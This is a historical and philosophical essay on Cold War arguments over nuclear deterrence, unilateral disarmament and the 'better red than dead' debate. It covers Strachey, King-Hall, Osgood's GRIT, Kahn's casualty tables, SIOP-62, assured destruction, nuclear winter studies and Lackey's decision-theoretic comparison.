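Fisher thought it was never right to decide a policy simply out of fear of the consequences. This is sensible advice to someone in a panic, but Toynbee feared other people's deaths as well as his own, and those deaths are a reason to choose one policy over another. Deterrence also depends on fear of consequences.

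*The Politics of Fear* (1960) quotes another passage, in which Fisher said that for all he knew, it was "within the providence of God" that the human race should destroy itself this way. He saw no evidence that mankind would last forever, and plenty in Scripture that it would not. But even if mankind must end someday, that does not justify running the risk now, just as a doctor still tries to prevent a patient's death today though the patient will die eventually.

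The historian A. J. P. Taylor made a more careful case for preferring Soviet rule. The Spectator (1958) reported his view that a few people, himself among them, would kill themselves rather than live under communism, but that this gave them no right to condemn the majority, who would prefer communism to death. The magazine replied that the hydrogen bomb had already kept the Russians from taking many steps they wanted to take, though it gave no examples and admitted that tension might set off an accidental war. Kristol complained in The Spectator's *The Question of the Bomb* (1958) that the debate overlooked a duller alternative. Europeans could buy fewer televisions and washing machines and pay for enough conventional forces to defend themselves, or they could go on relying on the bomb.

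### Soviet blackmail

The most thorough critic was John Strachey, a Labour member of Parliament and former war minister. In his pamphlet *The Pursuit of Peace*, Strachey (1960) agreed that total surrender would be better than national extinction. But he denied that Britain faced this choice, because surrendering could not end the danger of nuclear war, and such a war was unlikely if Britain stood firm.

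Taylor wanted Britain to abandon the hydrogen bomb, expel the Americans, and rely on fighter planes, a strong navy and defended ports. Frank Cousins, who led Britain's largest trade union, pointed out that the country had defended itself very well in the last war without nuclear weapons. Strachey answered that the English archers had done well at Agincourt without machine guns. He suggested that the Russians would not need to invade, because they could destroy one city, perhaps Taylor's own Oxford, and announce that they would destroy another every day until the government gave in.

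Taylor's side had two replies. The first was that nuclear weapons provoked an attack more than they deterred it, so Britain would be safer without them, "though not much". Strachey partly agreed, since he thought a neutral Britain might suffer less in the first exchange of a nuclear war. He also opposed the American Thor missiles based in England, because they stood unprotected in known places and took a long time to launch. A Soviet surprise attack could easily destroy them, so they were of little use for retaliation, but they were very threatening if the West fired first.

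The other reply was that Sweden, Switzerland, India and Yugoslavia had no nuclear weapons and nobody was blackmailing them. Strachey explained that neither superpower could press a neutral country hard without driving it toward the other. This is a good explanation, but the same rivalry would also protect a neutral Britain, as long as the Western alliance survived.

Strachey therefore also had to argue that a British departure might wreck NATO. The United States might replace Britain with a nuclear-armed West Germany, or the alliance might fall apart and tempt American leaders to strike before the balance tipped further. France provided a partial test when it left NATO's military command in 1966 and made the Americans close their bases. The alliance held together, and West Germany did not acquire its own bomb. But France had nuclear weapons and remained in the alliance, so its departure was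 less drastic than the one Taylor wanted for Britain.

The blackmail argument is weakest against the proposal that Britain give up the bomb but stay in NATO. The Soviet Union would still have had to consider American retaliation, though Europeans could doubt that an American president would risk New York for Oxford. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, called it "the basest hypocrisy" to renounce nuclear weapons and then shelter behind someone else's. That charge is fair against someone who thinks all reliance on nuclear weapons is wrong, but not against someone who objects only to the cost of a British force or to the spread of nuclear weapons. Strachey accepted that such a person could leave nuclear deterrence to the Americans.

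### Lost bargaining power

Bevan objected that unilateral disarmament would reduce Britain's influence. Unilateralists expected a neutral Britain to have more influence, but Strachey thought people would take less notice of a weak country. He reported that non-communists from uncommitted countries were dismayed to learn that anyone in Britain wanted to throw away its weapons and break its alliances.

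Britain took part in the 1963 talks in Moscow that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and it would probably not have been included without a bomb. This supports Bevan's argument, though only the United States and the Soviet Union could make the talks succeed or fail. Russell could also answer that influence was worth little if Britain used it to preserve its rank.

The loss would be far more serious if the whole West disarmed, because it would have no nuclear weapons left to trade for Soviet ones. Strachey thought unilateral disarmament could prevent nuclear war only if an entire alliance disarmed and surrendered, and that this would not happen. He asked unilateralists to imagine telling the Russians that, since any life was better than death, they should disarm and accept Western rule. Nobody bothered to give the Russians this advice, and Americans were just as unlikely to take it.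 Strachey quoted the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who imagined 100 or 200 million Chinese moving into American homes after a surrender. Strachey doubted this would happen but thought such fears were enough to rule out an American surrender.

### King-Hall's defense without weapons

Stephen King-Hall, a retired naval officer and former member of Parliament, accepted that a disarmed Britain could not stop an invasion, so he wanted it to prepare for an occupation. *Strategic Non-Violent Defense* (Keyes, 1981) describes how he set out his plan in his newsletter in 1957 and in the book *Defence in the Nuclear Age* in 1958. Under the plan, Britain would give up its nuclear weapons and most of its conventional forces, and a royal commission would study how civilians could resist without violence.

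King-Hall was a fierce anti-communist. He held that defense should protect a way of life rather than territory, and he thought nuclear weapons did this badly. Like Eisenhower's critics, he thought the weapons were too destructive to use against subversion or a small attack. Barraclough found few flaws in this criticism. If the West relied on the bomb, somebody would have to decide whether an attack was serious enough to justify using it, and a small war could grow until one side used it.

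King-Hall's plan for resistance was less convincing. He wanted a vigorous propaganda campaign to turn the Russian people against communism, but Strachey doubted that an all-powerful Soviet Union would let a helpless country run one. King-Hall also hoped that the British would keep their democratic ideals under occupation and perhaps convert the occupying troops. Strachey replied that the Poles had kept theirs partly because they could look to the West. If America stayed free and the British looked to it for rescue, a British surrender might make nuclear war more likely.

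Keyes cites the Danish resistance to Nazi Germany from 1940 to 1945 as evidence that non-violent resistance can work even against a ruthless occupier. The Danes frustrated the Germans in many ways, but the occupation ended because Allied armies defeated Germany. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 is closer to the case King-Hall had in mind. Unarmed civilians obstructed the Soviet-led troops, yet within a year the reforming leader had lost his post. Supporters can reply, as Keyes does, that both peoples improvised and that no country had trained for this kind of defense. The American scholar Gene Sharp later catalogued 198 methods of non-violent action, on the theory that rulers depend on their subjects' obedience. A government could test some of those methods without first giving up its weapons.

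### The Labour votes of 1960 and 1961

The dispute came to a vote at the Labour conference in Scarborough in October 1960. By then the party leadership had conceded a good deal. In April the government had cancelled Blue Streak, the rocket meant to carry British warheads, and Labour's new policy statement gave up the idea of an independent British nuclear force. *Labour Looks To U.S. For H-Bombs* reported in June that the party now relied on the United States to provide hydrogen bombs for Western defense. New Left Review's *Scarborough and Beyond* remarked that Gaitskell, who had defended the British deterrent a year earlier, now sheltered behind America without embarrassment.

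The main question at Scarborough was therefore the alliance. Gaitskell said that whether Britain itself had the bomb was not a matter of principle. He insisted that Britain stay in NATO and that NATO keep nuclear weapons as long as the Russians had them. He argued that anyone who was a unilateralist on principle was "driven to becoming a neutralist". CND had by then reached the same conclusion and favored leaving NATO. Denis Healey, another Labour member of Parliament, asked the unilateralists who would follow if Britain gave a lead.

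Brivati (1992), in *The campaign for democratic socialism 1960-1964*, gives the margins, which come from more than six million votes cast on each motion.

| Motion | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Official defense policy | Defeated | 297,000 |
| Motion from Cousins's transport workers | Carried | 43,000 |
| Motion from the engineering workers, the most plainly unilateralist | Carried | 407,000 |

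These totals do not measure the individual views of six million people, because each union cast all its affiliated members' votes as a single block. Cousins persuaded his union's delegates to back unilateralism without a mandate. Still, the defeats were only about a third as large as forecasters had expected, and Gaitskell's speech seems to have won over many delegates who were free to choose. He promised to "fight, and fight, and fight again, to save the party we love", according to the version printed in New Statesman's *Hugh Gaitskell, 1960* (2010).

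Labour's members of Parliament re-elected Gaitskell as leader that autumn by 166 votes to 81. His supporters formed the Campaign for Democratic Socialism, which sent arguments, model amendments and finished speeches to sympathetic union members. The engineers' and shop workers' unions turned against unilateralism in the spring of 1961. Brivati judges that the group's work mattered in some important unions but was never decisive on its own.

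In October 1961 the Labour conference at Blackpool rejected the unilateralist motion by more than two to one. But the leadership lost votes on American Polaris submarines and on German troops training in Wales, according to Jenkins's *A Decade of Programmes* (1961). Delegates could evidently support the alliance without accepting everything it required of Britain. In *The triviality of Labour politics* (1961), Peace News continued to call for giving up armed power altogether. It conceded that this was dangerous, but "far less dangerous" than Britain's existing course.

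### The American arguments

In the United States, the question was always whether a superpower should disarm. In 1955 the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, published *Speak Truth To Power*, a pamphlet that sought an alternative to violence. It argued that ten years of relying on military strength had failed. In its account, communist influence had grown, American hostility had helped communist dictators justify repression, and Americans had begun spying on one another in the name of freedom. It also argued that Americans had become harder to shock. The Italian bombing of Ethiopia in 1936 had outraged them, but they hardly noticed the destruction of Dresden a few years later.

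Communist gains in those years might have been larger without American arms, so they do not show that the arms were useless. The Quakers admitted that weapons had a deterrent effect but thought it was temporary, because past arms races had ended in war. They acknowledged that the horror of atomic weapons might break this pattern.

Kennan, the diplomat who had argued for patient containment in 1947, accepted nuclear weapons only as a temporary shield. In BBC radio lectures in 1957, published as *Russia, the Atom and the West*, he proposed that Soviet and Western troops pull back from each other in Central Europe. He suggested that continental countries rely more on militias that could make an occupation difficult, an idea similar to King-Hall's. Barraclough preferred this approach to a gesture by Britain alone because both sides would have to act. He agreed with Kennan that the West's existing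 terms for Germany amounted to demanding that the Soviets capitulate.

In a later interview with *The New York Times Magazine*, Kennan said that it was better to be red than dead. *Civil Defense*, a reply to him, objected that the United States had so far managed to avoid both. That would be a fair objection if Kennan had treated the two as the only options, but he did not. He preferred Soviet rule to nuclear war, but he did not ask the West to disarm alone. In 1981 he proposed that both superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals by half.

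The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm made a similar distinction in "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament", published in the journal *Daedalus* in 1960. He was willing to defend complete disarmament by one side, partly because he thought the Soviet Union had become a conservative state run by managers and no longer wanted world revolution. But he saw that neither superpower would accept it soon, so in practice he proposed limited steps, an idea he took from the psychologist Charles Osgood.

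### Osgood's small steps

Osgood developed the plan fully in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), where he called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government announces that it intends to reduce tension, makes a small concession that the rival can verify, and invites but does not require a response. It continues taking small steps for a while even if the rival does not respond. If the rival does respond, the next steps can be larger. If the rival tries to take advantage, the government resists firmly. Throughout, it keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate.

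Suppose a step adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of domination and would cut the chance of war by 1 point if the rival responded. If the chance of a response is 20 percent, the step cuts the chance of war by 0.2 points on average, so it is worth taking if war is more than half as bad as domination. If the chance of a response is only 1 percent, war would have to be more than ten times as bad. But a rival may dismiss a step that gives up very little as propaganda, and a step that gives up enough to convince him is more dangerous if he does not respond.

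President Kennedy took a step of this kind on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press printed his speech in full, and Khrushchev welcomed it. Within ten days the two governments agreed on a direct communications link, and in August they and Britain signed the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that this exchange of concessions supported the theory behind plans like Osgood's.

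The evidence is suggestive, but Kennedy's announcement was not the only possible cause. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, the Soviet Union was quarreling with China, and negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958. Kennedy also gave up little, because the United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could continue testing underground. The treaty did not stop the arms race. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles, up from 36 in 1962.

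Other attempts had mixed results. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March 1958, and the United States and Britain stopped that autumn, but the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing in September 1961. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended tests again in 1985, but the United States kept testing, and he ended the suspension after about eighteen months. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. But by then the Soviet Union was close to collapse and had strong reasons of its own to reduce its arsenal.

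## Casualty estimates and the price strategists would pay

Under Osgood's plan, both sides would keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. The U.S. government therefore had to decide how many deaths would deter the Soviet Union and how many American lives it would risk to protect Western Europe. From the late 1950s, strategists and officials gave figures for both.

### Kahn's table

Herman Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies, according to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010). Many Americans then believed that a nuclear war would wipe out humanity, as it does in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. Kahn answered, in a line the Hoover Institution quotes, that "disasters come in very different sizes." He listed them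 in a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states".

| American dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people, so in the last row, one in nine people survives. Kahn argued that a policy that reduced deaths from 80 million to 40 million would be very valuable, although either war would be the worst disaster in American history.

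Below the table, he asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. He thought most would not, and that they and their descendants could lead normal and happy lives. But he also wrote that about 4 percent of children were already born with serious defects, and that radiation from a war might raise that figure by a quarter, to about 5 percent.

He estimated recovery times by dividing the United States into an "A country" of the largest cities and a "B country" of small cities, towns and farms. He argued that if the Soviet Union destroyed the A country, the B country had enough people and industry to rebuild it, perhaps within ten years. He also cited the Soviet recovery from the Second World War. Germany had occupied territory with 40 percent of the Soviet population and destroyed a third of the country's wealth, yet by his account the Soviet Union rebuilt in six years.

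The comparison is weak because the Soviet Union had a large unoccupied interior, a working government and American supplies, and its losses came over four years rather than a few hours. Kahn listed seven optimistic assumptions behind his recovery times, including a favorable political environment, the survival of "bourgeois" virtues, and the unimportance of any effects he had neglected. A 1979 congressional study, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, agreed with Kahn that a few million survivors could run a fairly modern economy in favorable circumstances. But it said recovery would depend on whether they could organize themselves, which nobody knew how to predict. According to another passage on Atomic Archive, analysts had not yet properly formulated the problem of national recovery. Kahn's figures of 20 and 50 years were therefore guesses, though he was right that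 wars of different sizes would leave very different countries behind.

### How many Americans for Europe

In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), Kahn distinguished three kinds of deterrence. A country can deter a direct attack on itself, deter other extreme provocations by threatening a strategic attack, and deter smaller acts by threatening limited responses. The American promise to Europe was of the second kind. If the Soviet army invaded, the United States would attack the Soviet Union and accept the retaliation that followed.

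Kahn asked Americans how many of their own dead they would accept to keep this promise. Most said at first that fear of retaliation would never stop the United States from honoring its obligations. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, they usually named between 10 and 60 million, with most closer to 60 million, a third of the population. Kahn found nobody who would accept the loss of all 180 million. When he asked Europeans how many deaths they thought Americans would accept, they guessed only 2 to 20 million.

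Kahn asked only people he happened to meet, and someone who accepts 60 million deaths while talking in an office might decide differently as president. His question also assumed that the Soviet Union had already invaded, so the threat had failed, and carrying it out would not necessarily save Western Europe. Even so, the answers show why allies worried. If the Soviet Union could kill 100 million Americans, carrying out the threat could lead to more American deaths than almost anyone Kahn spoke to would accept.

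Kahn wanted to make the threat to start a nuclear war believable by reducing the number of Americans who would die in one, chiefly through shelters, evacuation and attacks on Soviet bombers and missiles. *Notes on Herman Kahn* objected that he grouped together very different provocations, including an invasion of Europe, a hydrogen bomb on London and the jamming of warning radars. Such a threat is much harder to believe as a response to jammed radars than to an invasion.

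A second difficulty, which Kahn partly recognized, was that preparing for war could make war more likely. He warned that Soviet leaders were most likely to strike if they thought an American attack was coming, and the preparations he favored could look like preparations for one. Suppose shelters would cut American deaths in a war from 80 million to 40 million. If they also doubled the chance of war, expected American deaths would stay the same, and expected Russian and European deaths would double.

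### Kahn's replies to his moral critics

In the best-known attack on the book, James R. Newman called it "a moral tract on mass murder: how to plan it, how to commit it" in *Scientific American*. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005) reprints the passage.

Kahn answered such critics in *In Defense of Thinking* (1962), comparing them to kings who punished messengers for bringing bad news. He argued that a surgeon is more useful if he is not thinking about the patient's wife and children, and that nobody expects a surgical textbook to call a tumor deplorable. He asked people who complained of his icy rationality, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" He also thought that exaggerating the danger was harmful, because people who believed that war must end in annihilation would make no preparations and might support either a preventive war or excessive concessions.

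Kahn was right that refusing to estimate deaths does not prevent them, but this answers only the critics who opposed making estimates at all. Newman charged that the calculations made mass killing look like an ordinary instrument of policy. Someone could also agree that nuclear war should be studied and still think Kahn was too ready to fight one. The surgeon comparison also leaves out consent, since a patient agrees to an operation.

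Kahn imagined a "Doomsday Machine" that would automatically destroy all human life if the Soviet Union committed certain acts. It would be cheap and terrifying, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill too many people. He then asked readers who would not risk three billion lives, the world's population at the time, whether risking half a billion or a billion was acceptable. Anyone who supported deterrence was already risking several hundred million lives.

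### Dulles's doubts and the official estimates

Officials were making similar calculations in secret. According to a White House memorandum (1954), Eisenhower had no doubt that the West would have to use atomic weapons quickly to defend Western Europe against a full-scale Soviet attack. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was the public face of this policy. Burr (2023), a historian of nuclear policy, reports that when officials briefed Dulles in 1955 on what hydrogen bombs would do, he did not believe them until they briefed him again.

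By the spring of 1958 Dulles had lost confidence in massive retaliation. A State Department record of a meeting with the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs shows him arguing that the policy had worked for eight years but would soon stop working. A nuclear exchange might make the Northern Hemisphere uninhabitable, or at least dangerous to live in, and he questioned whether the United States could survive one. The allies were starting to doubt that Americans would destroy themselves for Europe, and he thought they might accept the policy for another year or two, but not much longer. He believed no president would bomb the Soviet Union unless the attack on Europe was clear-cut and all-out.

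Defense officials disagreed about the remedy. General Maxwell Taylor of the army supported Dulles and wanted very small nuclear weapons to defend particular areas. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that only the full deterrent could save Turkey, and that abandoning it might lose the alliance. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, made the good point that the Soviet Union also had small weapons, along with far more soldiers.

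That year a secret committee of the National Security Council, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, imagined a Soviet attack in 1961 with 553 weapons. According to Burr's summary, 50 million of 179 million Americans would die, and American retaliation would kill 196 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies within thirty days. The committee still concluded that the balance of strength afterwards would favor the United States.

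### The first integrated war plan

In 1960 American planners combined the services' separate attack plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. The most revealing account of it is *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum by Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff.

The plan's single target list mixed air bases, missile sites, government centers and cities in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. With an hour's warning, nearly 900 aircraft and missiles could carry about 1,500 weapons to their targets. With 28 hours, about 2,300 aircraft and missiles could carry 3,400 weapons. The plan's sixteen options differed only in how many forces had time to get ready. Unless the president held back particular strikes, China would be attacked even if it had stayed out of the war.

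| People killed | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 37% of the population | 54% of the population |
| China | 10% of the population | 16% of the population |
| Eastern Europe | 1.4 million | 4.0 million |

Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives the Joint Chiefs' estimates from June 1961. An attack with the full force would kill 108 million of 217 million Soviet citizens and 104 million Chinese. The Joint Chiefs put the Soviet deaths at 54 percent of the population, but 108 million is 50 percent of 217 million, and nobody has explained the difference. The attack would also kill more than 2.6 million Poles, whose freedom was one of the West's stated aims.

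These estimates counted fallout deaths only in the first 72 hours. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who advised the Pentagon, later disclosed that the Joint Chiefs had given the White House a much higher figure in 1961, roughly 600 million, which included people whom fallout would kill in allied and neutral countries. Burr notes that historians have not found the document.

The National Security Archive reports that the army, the navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific all complained that the plan would kill too many civilians. Kaysen objected that it did not suit the war most likely to happen.

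### Kaysen's small first strike

That war was over Berlin. In the summer of 1961 Dean Acheson, Truman's former secretary of state, advised Kennedy that only a readiness to fight a nuclear war would deter Khrushchev from changing the city's status, according to The American Prospect (1994). American plans called for sending troops toward Berlin in growing numbers. Kaysen asked what would happen if the Soviets defeated three divisions at the East German border. The next step was the nuclear attack planned in SIOP-62, and he doubted that a president would order it. The attack was so large that the Soviet Union would see it coming and would certainly retaliate, probably against cities. The planners expected at least 16 million American deaths.

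Kaysen proposed preparing a much smaller surprise attack on the bombers and missiles that could reach the United States. He counted 46 bomber bases and 16 aiming points at missile sites, which made 62 targets for the first strike. About a third were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers could cover them all. The raid needed 55 to allow for losing 25 percent on the way. They would fly in low from many directions and drop their bombs within fifteen minutes. An hour later, other aircraft would strike 26 northern bases that Soviet bombers used for refueling. The United States would then tell Khrushchev that it would spare his cities if he spared American and European ones.

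He estimated that the first raid would kill between 500,000 and 1 million Soviet citizens, about a hundredth of the toll of the full plan. The American toll would depend on how many Soviet weapons survived. "In thermonuclear warfare, people are easy to kill," he wrote, and he estimated that even a few megatons on American cities would kill 5 to 13 million people, because so many lived in New York and Chicago.

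By Kaysen's own figures, the raid left little room for error. He assumed that each Soviet intercontinental missile had a yield of 7 megatons, so one surviving missile might be enough to kill millions. If the raid had a 90 percent chance of destroying each of the eight missile sites he allowed for, and those chances were independent, it would have only a 43 percent chance of destroying all eight. The missiles aimed at Western Europe were not among the first targets. Kaysen hoped that follow-up attacks or threats would deal with them, and he gave no estimate of European deaths.

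He admitted most of these uncertainties and asked only for a proper study. His main argument was that Kennedy might have to choose between a small attack and SIOP-62, and the small attack was clearly the better of those two. But Kennedy could also negotiate or accept a defeat. West Berlin had about 2.2 million people, and even after a fairly successful first strike, Soviet retaliation could have killed several times that many Americans. Acheson would have replied that the whole alliance was at stake, not just one city.

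Kaysen also warned that false alarms were dangerous under the existing plan. If the president recalled bombers that had launched on a false alarm, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. Commanders might therefore be reluctant to accept that an alarm was false once the bombers had taken off.

The first-strike study horrified some of Kennedy's staff. The National Security Archive reports that Kennedy knew of it but was more interested in finding ways to avoid using nuclear weapons.

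### No acceptable first strike

Within two years, a nearly bloodless success was no longer possible. In 1962 the air force asked for enough weapons to disarm the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that even with this larger force, about 100 Soviet missiles would survive an American attack in 1968. Those missiles could kill roughly 50 million Americans if fired at cities, a toll he considered unacceptable.

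The Net Evaluation Subcommittee reached the same conclusion in September 1963 for the years 1964 to 1968. When Kennedy asked whether American losses would be politically unacceptable even if the United States struck first, General Leon Johnson, who presented the report, said they would. McNamara added that even a surprise attack could not keep American deaths below 30 million. A paper published by the State Department gives the same figure for 1969, even if the United States expanded its force to 1,950 Minuteman missiles and spent $80 billion on defenses.

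Thirty million is well inside the range Kahn's acquaintances had said they would accept for Europe. McNamara called that number obviously unacceptable, and Kennedy agreed that the United States could not strike first. The Europeans who had guessed 2 to 20 million predicted the views of American leaders more accurately than Kahn's American acquaintances did.

### Assured destruction

McNamara chose a different standard for deciding how many weapons to buy. It was *assured destruction*, the ability to devastate the Soviet Union even after a Soviet first strike. In 1965 he defined this as killing a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroying about two-thirds of its industry. He later lowered the standard to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry, which still meant killing around 50 million people.

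His analysts arrived at such figures by calculating what each additional warhead would achieve.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet dead | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 77% |

Doubling the attack from 400 warheads to 800 adds 22 million dead but only one percentage point of industrial damage. McNamara used this to resist the services' demands for more weapons. It was a good reason to stop buying them, but it didn't show what would deter the Soviet leaders. A supporter of a smaller force could argue that the loss of Moscow alone would be enough. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* doubted that the low figures then in circulation were enough, warning that the threat of 10 million Russian dead might fail in a crisis if the Soviet leaders thought waiting would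 be worse for them.

Assured destruction also reversed Kaysen's approach to civilians. He had tried to spare Soviet cities so that Khrushchev would have a reason to spare American ones. Under assured destruction, McNamara measured success by how many people the United States could kill. He believed this would make war less likely, because neither side could gain by striking first, but it meant accepting a far worse war if deterrence failed.

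Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, found that in practice both governments kept looking for new weapons or plans to escape their vulnerability, although the technical basis for a lasting balance existed by the mid-1960s. Meanwhile, according to a 1967 government report cited by Burr, a Soviet surprise attack could have killed 48 million Americans in 1964 and would be able to kill 91 million by 1968.

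### Fire, smoke and famine

Most of these estimates were too low because the planners counted mainly blast effects. At the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's 1959 hearings, *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, the Pentagon scientist Frank Shelton testified that a 10-megaton bomb would flatten brick apartment houses up to 7 miles away and ignite light kindling up to 25 miles away. The area within 25 miles is nearly thirteen times as large as the area within 7. Not all of it would burn, but a study that leaves out fire could miss a large share of the deaths.

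In 1983 a group of scientists that included the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight for months and freeze much of the land. Sagan (1983) called this a possible "global climatic catastrophe". Biologists who worked with the group wrote that they could not exclude the extinction of the human species. Kahn had assumed that the effects he neglected would be unimportant, but one of them, the smoke's effect on climate, might kill more people than the bombs.

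The first calculations used a simple model without oceans or seasons. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a fuller model, found much milder cooling and judged the chance of extinction vanishingly small. Later models again produced severe cooling that lasted years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues combined a climate model with models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve. The figure of 5 billion deaths that Burr mentions comes from this study, which assumes that a war between the United States and Russia puts 150 million tons of soot into the stratosphere and that international food trade stops. The bombs themselves kill about 360 million people in this scenario. A war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion.

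Scientists still dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory simulated an Indian-Pakistani war in 2018 and found that most of the smoke stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Critics replied that the team had modeled a suburb with too little to burn. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at every stage, from the choice of targets to the response of farms. The number of deaths also depends on what survivors do. Morgan Rivers and colleagues argued in 2024 that continued trade and rapid changes in crops and diets could prevent much of the famine, but a nuclear war might destroy the cooperation this would require.

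Even the worst of these estimates falls short of extinction. Xia and colleagues estimate that more than a billion people would still have enough to eat, and that countries such as Australia and New Zealand would do much better than average. To kill everyone, a war would have to wipe out these distant populations too, perhaps through later wars or diseases that the models don't include. That is possible, but the research does not directly support it.

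The belief that nuclear war would cause human extinction has also had drawbacks. *Critique of nuclear extinction*, an essay addressed to the peace movement, complained that activists were almost completely unprepared for the politics that would follow a nuclear war or crisis. Its hypothetical example was a limited war in the Middle East that killed a few hundred thousand people and led the United States to declare a state of emergency and round up dissidents.

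Russell's argument against Hook is weaker if nuclear war is very unlikely to cause extinction. Under the earlier assumptions, war is about 109 times as bad as domination if the chance of extinction is 10 percent, but only about 11 times as bad if the chance is 0.1 percent. But the famine research also suggests that a war with survivors would be much worse than Kahn's table implies. Ten times as bad as domination may be too low an estimate for a war that kills 5 billion people, most of them in countries that took no part in it. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues studied, more people would starve in India alone than the bombs would kill in all the countries at war.

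## Philosophers' calculations of 1982 and 1983

In the early 1980s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were deploying new missiles in Europe, academic philosophers returned to the choice between nuclear war and Soviet domination and treated it as a problem in decision theory, the formal study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) placed Russell's and Toynbee's books in a "first wave" of moral writing on nuclear weapons. The new writers weighed the same two dangers but tried to specify which rule a government should use and what it would have to believe about the probabilities.

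The philosopher Jefferson McMahan observed in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986) that opponents of nuclear weapons tended to describe the horrors of war and play down the Soviet threat, while supporters did the reverse. Filling in a table of probabilities had the practical advantage of requiring a figure for both dangers.

### Lackey's count of the dead

Douglas Lackey, the critic of Russell's ultimatum, published "Missiles and Morals" in the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in the summer of 1982. He compared three policies for the United States:

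- *Superiority*: keep the ability to retaliate, seek the ability to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, and threaten to strike first.
- *Equivalence*: keep the ability to retaliate, and threaten only retaliation.
- *Unilateral nuclear disarmament*: stop maintaining the ability to retaliate, while keeping conventional forces.

Superiority does badly in such a comparison, because a rival who fears a first strike has a reason to strike first. The choice between equivalence and disarmament is closer. Lackey estimated that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Nobody would retaliate against Soviet cities after a one-sided attack, and the Soviet Union would have fewer targets to hit, since it aimed many of its weapons at American missile silos and bomber bases.

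Let *d* be the chance of a two-sided war under deterrence and *u* the chance of a one-sided attack after disarmament. If the ratio is exactly fifteen, deterrence costs fewer lives on average only if

15 × *d* < *u*.

If a disarmed United States faced a 30 percent chance of attack, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 2 percent. Lackey did not believe that deterrence made nuclear war fifteen times less likely, so he concluded that a utilitarian, who judges policies by their total good and bad effects, should reject it.

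The inequality leaves out Soviet rule that comes about without a nuclear attack. Lackey discussed nuclear blackmail elsewhere but treated lives saved and lost as the primary effects. Anyone who thinks domination is a grave loss even if nobody dies has to add it to the calculation.

### Three rules

The probabilities and losses in this table are invented, except that a two-sided war is fifteen times as bad as a one-sided attack, as in Lackey's estimate. Domination counts as a loss of 1.

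| Policy | Two-sided war (loss 30) | One-sided attack (loss 2) | Domination without attack (loss 1) | Any disaster | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | 10% | 0% | 2% | 12% | 3.02 |
| Equivalence | 4% | 0% | 5% | 9% | 1.25 |
| Disarmament | 0% | 5% | 25% | 30% | 0.35 |

**Maximizing expected value** means choosing the policy with the smallest expected loss, which here is disarmament, at 0.35. The break-even ratio is based on this rule. The result depends heavily on the 4 percent chance of war under equivalence. At 1 percent the two policies tie, and at half a percent equivalence is better, with an expected loss of 0.20. If only deaths counted, the tie would come at a third of 1 percent. Counting domination as a loss too therefore triples the risk of war that a supporter of deterrence can accept.

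Another rule is to **choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad**. Disarmament is best again, because its worst outcome is a one-sided attack, which is less bad than the two-sided war that could follow from either armed policy. The rule ignores probabilities, so disarmament would still be best if the chance of war under equivalence were one in a billion and disarmament made Soviet rule certain. The rule is most appealing when nobody can assign probabilities, a condition called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* acknowledges that eliminating the worst case is tempting under such uncertainty but warns that doing so raises serious problems.

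Even this rule supports disarmament only if disarmament rules out a two-sided war. If the United States might rearm in a crisis and then fight, all three policies have the same worst outcome, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one over another.

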